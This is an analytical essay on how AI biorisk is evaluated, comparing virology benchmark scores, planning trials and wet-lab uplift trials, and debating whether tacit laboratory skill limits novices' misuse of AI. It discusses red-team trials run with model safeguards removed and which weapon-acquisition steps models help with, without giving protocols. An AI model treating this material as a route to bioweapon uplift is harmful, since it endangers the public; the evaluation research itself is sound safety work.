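TroubleshootingBench, another of the four, is not multiple choice. PhD scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps significantly. They then introduced errors, described the failed results and asked what had gone wrong. ProtocolQA, an older test, is similar but uses well-known published procedures and more obvious errors. The table shows the results for the GPT-5.6 models.

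| Test | Questions | Expert score used as threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon set | 60 | 80% | 84.1% (refusals counted as correct) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 350 | 31% | 55.5% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.0% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 43.5% |

The models fall short of the expert threshold only on ProtocolQA, the test based on published procedures. If they lacked tacit knowledge in particular, we would expect them to do worst, compared with experts, on the unpublished procedures in TroubleshootingBench. The comparison is rough, because different people set each threshold (12 experts for TroubleshootingBench and 19 for ProtocolQA), but it gives no sign that the questions labelled "tacit" draw on something unusually hard for a model trained on text.

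### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is widely used, including by OpenAI, Anthropic and several developers of open models. Virologists with doctorates wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test covers methods that could have harmful uses but leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

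SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to set the human baseline. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, could use any source except AI and their colleagues, and scored 22.1 percent on average. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the virologists answered questions within their own specialities, so the models did not outscore them merely by having broader knowledge.

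That sounds very poor for specialists, but much of it comes from the scoring. If a question has six statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

chance of a fully correct answer = *q*⁶

A virologist who judges 78 percent of individual statements correctly would therefore answer only 22 percent of the questions correctly. The next table makes the same conversion for other results. The novice scores come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 60 of the questions to people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology.

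| Who answered | Score | Implied accuracy on a single statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet access | 5.1% | 61% |
| Virologists | 22.1% | 78% |
| Novices with internet access and AI | 27.7% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 91% |

The right-hand column is only an illustration, since real questions vary in length and a person who misunderstands the situation will probably get several statements wrong at once. But it shows that a model can score two and a half times as high as the experts without knowing two and a half times as much. The scoring rule also affects comparisons over time. OpenAI reported an average human score of 40 percent in August 2025 and 22.1 percent in July 2026, probably because the later figure uses the stricter rule.

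Models quickly overtook the virologists. Claude went from below the expert baseline to well above it within a year. In 2025 the leading reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering) outscored 94 percent of the virologists. In SecureBio's 2026 tests, GPT-5.6's best score was 53.5 percent, close to the 55.5 percent OpenAI measured.

Open-weight models have reached a similar level. In November 2026, Reflection AI published results for 13 of them on a revised version of the test, using only the 107 questions that need no picture. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent, against 21.1 percent for experts. Because the questions were selected differently, we can't rank it against GPT-5.6. Still, anyone can now use a model that no company can monitor or withdraw to get better answers to questions like these than a typical virologist would give.

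The ban on asking colleagues makes the virologists look weaker than they would be at work, where someone with a failed experiment would probably ask a colleague first. But the ban does not explain the whole gap, since o3 matched even a top team of virologists.

### Whether the answers were ever tacit

Writing a question with an answer key requires putting the answer into words, which rules out most of Collins's somatic knowledge (bodily skill) and collective knowledge (picked up from a group). It leaves relational knowledge, which people could write down but haven't. OpenAI's "tacit knowledge" questions fit this category well, since a person would have to find the right contact to answer them. Collins did count relational knowledge as tacit, so the label is not simply false, but it is the only one of the three kinds that stops being tacit once someone publishes it.

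OpenAI's "troubleshooting" questions fit the concept of tacit knowledge less well, because knowledge gained from experience need not be tacit. A driver may need years in a town to learn that one road floods after heavy rain, but can then tell a visitor in a sentence.

The models' success also casts doubt on the label "tacit". A language model can't have learned the answer to such a question by asking a researcher or trying a protocol. If it reliably answers correctly, the answer must have been in its training text, perhaps in a thesis or on a forum, or must follow from other things in that text. So the better models do on these questions, the less reason there is to think the answers were missing from the written record. The answers were hard for a person to find with a search engine, but the models had read more than any person could.

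Knowledge that a model can write down may still have been tacit for human experts. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o transcripts in which children had made mistakes, along with replies from novice and expert tutors, and had it write out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. People who had never taught maths then received either these steps or steps that expert tutors had described in interviews. Those who received the model's steps came closer to the experts' standard. The experts apparently knew things that they had not managed to say, and the model put some of them into words.

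GPT-4o also rated the tutors' replies, although Cho and colleagues compared its ratings with those of experienced tutors. More importantly for laboratory work, a transcript of text tutoring records everything the tutor did, whereas a written account of an experiment leaves out how the scientist's hands moved. Even a complete description may not help a beginner do the work, as the bicycle example shows.

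The picture questions come closest to Polanyi's original idea. In the revised virology test, 172 of the 279 questions need an image. A virologist may recognise what is wrong in a photograph without being able to list the signs, much as people recognise a friend's face. A model can also learn to do this from examples, without anyone writing down a rule. These questions could therefore test knowledge that is actually tacit, but they make up only part of one exam, and Reflection AI's scores exclude them.

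### From a right answer to a working experiment

To benefit from a model's knowledge, someone whose experiment has failed must notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately, get a correct diagnosis, believe it rather than a wrong one, and carry out the remedy by hand. The tests cover the diagnosis. The question's author has already noticed the problem and, as an expert, knows which details to include, whereas a novice may leave out the one detail that matters because it looked normal.

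Suppose a novice succeeds at each of the other four steps 70 percent of the time. Even if the model were always right, the repair would succeed only 24 percent of the time. The novice could raise that figure by asking again, sending a photograph or repeating the experiment, but a written test can't measure by how much.

The novices' results are the clearest evidence that doing well on these tests is different from having laboratory skill. Using AI, people who had studied subjects such as English and film scored higher than virologists, after spending at most an hour and a half on each question. That doesn't mean they had learned virology or could do a virologist's lab work. The virologists got nearly four in five questions wrong in their own fields, but presumably they still run successful experiments, where they can look at the sample, try something and see whether it works.

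Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. They argue that existing tests focus almost entirely on whether a model gives the right answer and hardly at all on uplift over traditional sources of information. They consider multiple-choice results relevant but insufficient for judging risk. Zhang and colleagues supplied part of the missing comparison by finding that novices answered questions much better with AI than with the internet alone, though this doesn't show that AI would also help them do the work itself.

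SecureBio's overall judgement of GPT-5.6 was also narrower than the model's test scores might suggest. It concluded that the model could give substantial uplift to some people, such as laboratory experts with little computing experience. These experts already have the manual skill that a written answer can't supply.

### The evaluators' case

Evaluators can reply that a lack of unpublished know-how has stopped real projects, including some British attempts to build a laser, whether or not sociologists would call that know-how tacit. If a model can supply even part of what those builders needed to learn through personal contact, it removes an obstacle that search engines left in place. It may also remove a safeguard, because a scientist who gets a detailed question from a stranger can ask what it is for, refuse to answer or tell someone about it. When the question goes to an open-weight model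 on a private computer, no other person sees it.

The tests are also more useful for ruling out danger than for proving it. A model that can't diagnose a problem from an expert's description is unlikely to help a novice who describes it badly, so a low score is fairly good reassurance. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. OpenAI treats its results this way, calling its classification of GPT-6 Astra as a high biological risk precautionary and adding that laboratory studies may change it. Counting refusals as correct makes sense for ruling out danger, because it reduces the risk of declaring a knowledgeable model safe. But leading models now pass most of these tests, so their scores no longer offer reassurance and show little about how much the danger has grown.

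This defence justifies running the tests, but not calling what they measure tacit knowledge. In one essay, Anthropic defines tacit knowledge as including both skills that are hard to verbalise, such as noticing subtle visual cues, and "received wisdom", such as the unwritten parts of a protocol. It then describes advanced AI as a possible source of otherwise tacit knowledge, and later lists tacit knowledge among the things that text-based trials leave out. Both statements can be true, but only if the first is mainly about unwritten advice and the second is mainly about skill.

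Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude, from tasks done entirely on computers, that language models may be lowering the historical barrier of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. They say that the effect in a physical laboratory remains an open question. But the book they cite on that barrier, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, includes evidence from Stepnogorsk, where written protocols were not enough and answers to written questions would not have replaced the work that followed.

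In AI testing, then, the meaning of "tacit" has shifted from "cannot be put into words" to something closer to "hard to find in writing". The tests measure whether a model can give correct written advice on a laboratory problem that an expert has described well, including advice that is hard to find by searching. "Unpublished troubleshooting knowledge" would be a more accurate name. Calling it tacit knowledge can lead some readers to take a score of 84 percent as proof that practical skill no longer matters, and others to dismiss the score because skill can't be written down. Those who dismiss it would overlook that a novice no longer needs to know the right person to get some of this advice.

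## Experiments that measured uplift in people

Researchers measure uplift directly by giving two groups the same task and comparing how well they do. One group can use the internet and an AI model, while the other can use only the internet. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should be alike on average except for their access to the model.

Chance can still put the better workers in one group, especially if the groups are small. Researchers therefore report a p-value, which is how often luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Many also give a 95 percent interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. A result that is not significant may mean that the model had no effect, or that the trial was too small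 to detect the effect.

### Planning trials of 2023 and 2024

In the first trials, participants wrote plans. These trials used models that developers have long since replaced, so the results are now of historical interest.

RAND, working with Gryphon, compared 15 teams that planned a biological attack on paper, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) states that RAND's 2024 report found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the language model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large almost two times in three. With only 15 teams, however, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect.

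Casagrande had suspected that the teams were inexperienced with chatbots. They also had to use public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. The trial therefore measured what those people could get from the public versions that year, which may be less than the models could have given them.

OpenAI's trial, published in January 2024, had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had studied some biology. Some had only the internet, while others also had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker restrictions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the written answers of biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those of biologists without it. For students, the difference was 0.25 points. For completeness, GPT-4 users scored higher by 0.82 points among biologists and 0.41 points among students. None of these differences was statistically significant.

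The biologists gained more than the students, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI mainly helped beginners. The difference may be noise, but it also fits Casagrande's view that trained people can reject a model's bad answers. The trial's main weakness is that it scored written answers, and nobody knows how much an extra 0.88 points on a written answer would change the chance of carrying out the work.

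### Planning trials with newer models

Anthropic's trials in 2025 found larger effects. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes the first, in which company employees and outside participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Novices with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat better than those without a model, but even the best plan written with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

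Anthropic repeated the trial with its Claude 4 models, with safeguards removed. Participants had up to two days. Each group had eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Graders from Deloitte scored the plans on the key steps of the acquisition pathway. Anthropic reported that people with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors.

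With only eight to ten people in a group, one unusually able person can noticeably shift the average. The participants came from two contractors that recruit people for AI projects, so they may have been better than most novices at using a chatbot. Graders can also judge only the written plan, so a plan that covers every step in the rubric will score well even if its author could not carry out any of them.

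By 2026 Anthropic was running such trials with biologists who had doctorates but no expertise in weapons. Their virology protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, according to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the Mythos Preview system card. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, so either progress was uneven or the trial was too small to rank models this close together. In a second trial, on a catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and credible, according to *CB Threat Models*, another page of the same notes.

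A much larger planning trial, published in July 2026, found less uplift. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 participants for scenarios covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon, about 140 of them for biology. The biology participants had passed at least one university-level course in the life sciences but had not finished a degree in the subject. Ackerman and Wilson, who had earlier complained that tests of AI do not compare it with traditional sources, co-wrote the paper.

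Gupta and colleagues split participants into three groups. One planned with the internet alone, another planned with an unreleased Amazon model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and then revised the plan with it on the second. This let the researchers separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts who did not know which plans had involved a model then graded each plan four to six times.

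Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that a model gave "material uplift" only if it produced a statistically significant increase of at least a tenth of the scale on one or more measures, for both new and revised plans. The model met this strict standard only for radiological plans, though in biology the experts rated its instruction as equal to a specialist teacher's in 19 percent of cases.

Such a rule prevents false alarms but misses some real help, so "no material uplift" is a weaker finding than "no uplift". The comparison for revised plans is also flawed because no group spent a second day revising without the model, so nobody can tell how much of an improvement came from the model rather than the extra day. As in every planning trial, the graders had to guess how likely the plans were to succeed, because nobody carried them out.

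Amazon's result makes it hard to say that planning uplift in biology has simply grown with each new generation of models. It does not contradict Anthropic's result, though, because the two studies used different models, participants and definitions of success.

### Biology tasks on a computer

Using questions with known answers removes some of the guesswork from grading. Zhang and colleagues, whose novices outscored virologists on a written test, used eight sets of such tasks. Ten people without a science background worked on the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, each working either with models or without them. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

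People with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is the clearest uplift in any of the trials, and there is little doubt that it is real for these tasks, because the whole interval is well above 1. People with models also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post criticizing the study, points out that novices answered about 5 percent of questions correctly without models and 17 percent with them. Even with models, they got about five in six wrong. These rates give a ratio of about 3.5, so the published 4.16 presumably comes from a different way of averaging. The post also notes that the task closest to misuse gave the noisiest results. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key published paper for that task, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

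The written results depend on only ten people, however many questions each answered. Some participants had experience testing models, which is unusual for a novice. Participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to use AI when it wasn't allowed, but also little reason to persist with a hard question without it.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, perhaps because the novices asked the wrong questions or overruled correct replies. So even for tasks done on a computer, a model's own test score is a poor measure of what its user will achieve.

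### Two small pilots at the bench

Anthropic ran a wet-lab trial in 2024 with eight people, some using Claude and some using only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, because everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested. But the procedures were fairly basic, and a model can't provide uplift on a task that everyone can already do.

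Los Alamos National Laboratory ran the second pilot, which Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its users' favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five with the model had succeeded. The paper gives the total for the group without it as three of five, but describes only two successes in that group, one on each attempt.

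Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's results show what a novice can do unaided. Romero-Severson and colleagues treated the pilot as practice for later studies and were more interested in how people used the model than in which group did better. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could use video and sound, had repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model didn't do this, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

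They concluded that a good trial needs a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, because otherwise there is little room to see an effect. The next trial used such a task but had the opposite problem.

### Active Site's trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial was the largest and longest of its kind when the paper was published. The 153 participants could each attend 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

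Participants were randomly assigned, 76 to the internet-only group and 77 to the group with models. The group with models could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

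Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included useless ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. Together, the tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is safe to study and can't reproduce on its own.

Active Site's main measure, fixed in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed them, compared with five of the 76 people without access. The ratio of the first group's success rate to the second's is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a p-value of 0.759. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the group with models would have given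 it the higher rate.

The full rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the paper.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
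| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Models helped most clearly with growing cells. Among all participants, the difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, it was significant, with 80 percent succeeding with models and 62.5 percent without (p = 0.025). People with models also finished this task about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues compared several tasks in two sets of people, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance.

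The last row of the table also shows why analysts should not treat stages as independent. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, we would expect between 2 and 3 percent of each group to complete all three core tasks. The actual rate was about twice as high in one group and three times as high in the other, which suggests that the same capable people tended to succeed at both.

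Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, but they may have given none, and a fivefold increase is very unlikely.

The researchers then split the work into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step in the group with models than in the group without them. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site's summary divides the work differently and reports 16 of 17. The step counts overlap as evidence, because someone who gets through an early step is more likely to be counted in later ones. The results still suggest that models helped more people start and get further before they failed.

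Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without models grew more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because a demonstration conveys manual work better than text does. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although this was the closest a chatbot offered to showing someone their lab bench.

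People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells than people who used them less. This is evidence against the idea that lighter users would have succeeded if they had asked more, but it isn't conclusive, because people who are struggling may ask more often.

The trial's main weakness was its size. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but the actual rates were around 6 percent. At those rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The design also left out much of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately, so the trial hardly tested joining stages together, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers so important.

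The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial. The Forum and another funder each had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Kathleen Vogel, who had studied the New York poliovirus laboratory, was also on the board.

### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 generalist forecasters with strong records what share of each group in the experiment would complete the core tasks.

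| Who predicted | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Generalist forecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, much like the weapons veterans whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed. The comparison between the groups is rough, though, because there were only 17 virologists.

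Learning the trial's result changed respondents' view of the danger only a little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That seems reasonable, since the trial had wide intervals and ruled out very large effects in mid-2025 but not smaller ones.

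### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many readers took the trial as proof that people can't learn laboratory skills from a chatbot. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, tested this interpretation by reading the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, the one core task on which the group with access to models had done slightly worse.

Participants first had to choose the right components from a list and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, with no laboratory skill. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones, according to the original analysis. Only 12 finished the task, so it looked as though the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the laboratory work.

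But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see which components each person used in their last attempt, and counted again.

| Where the attempt ended | Original count | New count |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong components | 4 | 27 |
| Right components, wrong method | not separated | 4 |
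| Failed with no such error found | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the new count, 33 people chose the right components, and 29 of them also used the right method. The other 31 people who had requested materials could not have succeeded on their last attempt, however skilled they were, because they were trying to build the wrong thing or using a method that wouldn't work.

The transcripts suggest that some of these errors came from the models, which often gave wrong advice about components, especially when a question was badly worded. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models gave many incorrect answers in this task. Participants may also have caused some errors by misreading good advice or leaving out a detail the model needed. It matters less which of these caused an error, because a better model can also correct for a vague question.

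Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on the success rate at the bench, because the 29 had already managed to make a workable plan. They may have been more careful or more able than the 31 who hadn't, some of whom would surely have failed at the bench too. If all 31 had failed, the rate for the 60 people who requested materials would be 20 percent. If the 31 had succeeded half as often as the 29, it would be about 30 percent. The 41 percent is an upper bound only if the people with bad plans were no better at bench work than those with good ones, which is a fairly safe assumption.

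If a perfect adviser had put all 60 on the right track and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. More than half of the 60 would still not have finished within eight weeks. Bad advice and missing skill both held people back, but the original analysis attributed nearly all of the failures to missing skill.

These counts cover only the people who had access to models. The internet-only group did about as well on the task, at 18 percent, so its members must have made mistakes too, and better advice from websites might have helped them just as much. The reanalysis is better evidence about why models didn't help in 2025 than about how hard the task is for everyone.

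### From test scores to the bench

Zhang's study and Active Site's trial used largely the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so the age of the models can't explain the difference in results. In Zhang's study, the models made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, but the results were also consistent with no improvement.

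Hong and colleagues suggest that novices ask worse questions than the experts who write the tests, and may not know how to get the best from a model. According to the reanalysis, the models were also sometimes wrong about a task that tests of this kind are supposed to cover. Such an error loses only one mark on a test, but early in a long procedure it can waste weeks of good work.

The choice of task matters as much as the choice of model. A trial can easily miss a real effect if its task is so easy that everyone succeeds, as in Anthropic's pilot, or so hard that almost nobody does, as with Active Site's main measure. The clearest signal in the lab came from the cell-growing task, which about half the people without models completed. The next trial would benefit from more tasks of that difficulty.

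It is harder to tell how much has changed since 2025. Planning trials found no clear effect with 2023 models and a strong one with Claude 4, but Amazon's stricter trial found no material uplift in biology in 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes in the 2025 transcripts and responded better to poor questions. This is good reason to expect more uplift if someone repeats the trial, but the reanalysis didn't measure uplift because no new novices tried the improved advice in a laboratory. The forecasters, who answered before this reanalysis, expected only 7 percent of people with access to models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030.

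All three bench trials also used novices, though a strong model may help experienced biologists most. In Anthropic's trials, PhD biologists wrote protocols but did not carry them out. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but this judgement did not come from a bench trial. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR later urged the company to run more evaluations with people. There is some indirect evidence from ordinary science. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

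Trials with experts would be harder to run. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation that took part in Active Site's trial, notes that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is hard to define when the work is new. Even the trial with novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which AI companies released four new leading models. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, independently of model releases, and using them to check how to interpret results from quicker written tests. It considers the shortage of people who can organise such trials a bigger obstacle than the cost.

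## Does missing laboratory skill keep the risk low?

People who doubt that chatbots will help novices make biological weapons often rely on this argument:

1. Making a biological weapon takes tacit skill.
2. People get that skill only from practice and from other people.
3. AI supplies only explicit knowledge.
4. Therefore AI adds little to the risk from novices.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley comes close to defending the whole claim, but in her December 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, she said she couldn't rule out that someone would use AI to make a biological weapon. She wanted analysts to estimate how much a new technology would help, whether by nothing, half a percent or 10 percent, and she agreed that 10 percent would be a lot.

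A simpler argument, common in 2024, was that language models provided no new information. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond that of internet access alone, and cited a US national commission on biotechnology that had reasoned this way. This argument fails once a model gives better advice than a search engine. The argument from missing laboratory skill could still hold then, because its premise is that advice doesn't supply that skill.

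### Whether a weapon takes tacit skill

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes biology as a trade that people learn by apprenticeship, more like plumbing or surgery than like other sciences. Almost every step involves moving small amounts of liquid. A protocol may say to do this gently, but how gently depends on the material, the instrument and the room, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. A reader who had worked with DNA objected in the comments that basic coordination is enough for most of this work. Active Site's trial supports that objection. Most novices passed a warm-up task in measuring small volumes, so the main difficulty of the core tasks lay elsewhere.

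Olvera and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. The cult had an estimated $1 billion, yet nobody was harmed when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop. Olvera says the cult's specialists included microbiologists, who failed because they had no experience with the particular steps involved. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that the staff had no expertise in biology, except perhaps the head of the programme, whose knowledge was in another area. If Olvera is right, the case suggests that ordinary training in biology isn't enough. If the staff instead lacked that training, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says, the case shows only that untrained people failed without a good adviser, and leaves open what they could have done with one.

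The rarity of biological attacks is weak evidence that they are hard to carry out. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and almost none of the recipients attack anyone. Lack of motive could therefore explain much of the rarity.

Brent and McKelvey most directly challenge the premise that making a weapon requires tacit skill. Their main case is the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and learned mostly from online sources, yet he took the project from first idea to use. Turner's *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a detailed summary of the paper, notes that he had to do more than follow instructions: he also had to work around practical constraints, choose between alternatives and repeatedly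 solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey assert that his chemistry was more complex than handling DNA and cells in work with animal viruses. If an untrained person managed the harder task, they reason, we shouldn't presume that the easier one requires an apprenticeship.

Brent and McKelvey break tacit knowledge down into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing a procedure, and ask whether a model can describe each one in words. The first version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), names the three models they tested: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In dialogues about producing a virus, they found the models' guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

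That conclusion goes further than the dialogues support, because they can show that advice is accurate but not that a novice could carry it out. Most of Active Site's novices failed, even though they had newer models than the ones in the dialogues.

The Norwegian case is stronger evidence, but only for the narrower claim that a person can do difficult technical work without a teacher. It doesn't show how many people could. It also doesn't show that the work required no tacit skill, because someone who spends months solving problems at a bench may well acquire some. The attacker succeeded in 2011 without a chatbot. If online text and persistence were enough for him, the baseline for such a person was already high, and AI might mainly save him time or help people who would otherwise have given up.

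### From chemistry to biology

Brent and McKelvey's comparison is about complexity, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more concerned with variability. A flat-pack wardrobe may take sixty steps to assemble, but the steps work the same way in every house. Bread takes fewer than ten, yet a recipe that works in one kitchen can fail in another because the flour is different or the room is colder. A chemical project could therefore be more complex than a biological one and still be easier to learn from text.

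In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explained that chemical agents and nuclear materials are more stable than living organisms. She said she would worry about a technology that made organisms behave more predictably, because it would remove a difficulty that other weapons don't have. Olvera adds that trace impurities usually do little harm in chemistry, but a single stray bacterium can multiply until it ruins a culture.

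The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried both chemical and biological weapons, which allows a rough comparison. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, according to Transformer, while its biological attempt harmed nobody. The cult's money, leaders and need for secrecy were much the same in both cases. This is only one group, and different people may have worked on the two projects, but the result fits the view that success in chemistry is a poor guide to success in biology.

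### How long the skill takes to learn

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, accept that laboratory work takes skill but doubt that all of that skill is hard to acquire. They wrote the essay with four colleagues, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. They note that tacit knowledge is usually divided into kinds, but they think the time each skill takes to learn and whether an attacker needs it matter more for judging risk.

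| Skill | What it involves | Their estimate of the time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Separate movements with clear signs of success | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol | Doing every step in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol | Adjusting to equipment, scale, organism or local conditions | Months to years |
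| Diagnosing new failures | Finding causes that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that calling all of these "tacit knowledge" makes them look like one high barrier. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which have good training materials, take weeks to learn and often allow a fair amount of error. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer living systems, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

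These figures show that the skills are common, but not that people usually learn them alone. Students on a biology course have teachers, a working laboratory and classmates to copy. The teenagers are better evidence because they worked outside institutions, but we are less likely to hear about those who failed.

The times in the table are also estimates from experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has tried to work out how long people take to lose such expertise, told Hear This Idea that nobody has a reliable way to measure how long they take to gain it. She cited research suggesting that skills people can't put into words take several months to a year to learn. Experienced scientists may well underestimate these times, since the virologists who made forecasts for Active Site's trial expected far more novices to succeed than did.

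The trial lasted only eight weeks, which is too short to settle the matter. Jia and colleagues say that learning to carry out a protocol and recognise common failures takes months, so they could reply that many participants ran out of time. Someone who believes the skill takes years would also have expected this result.

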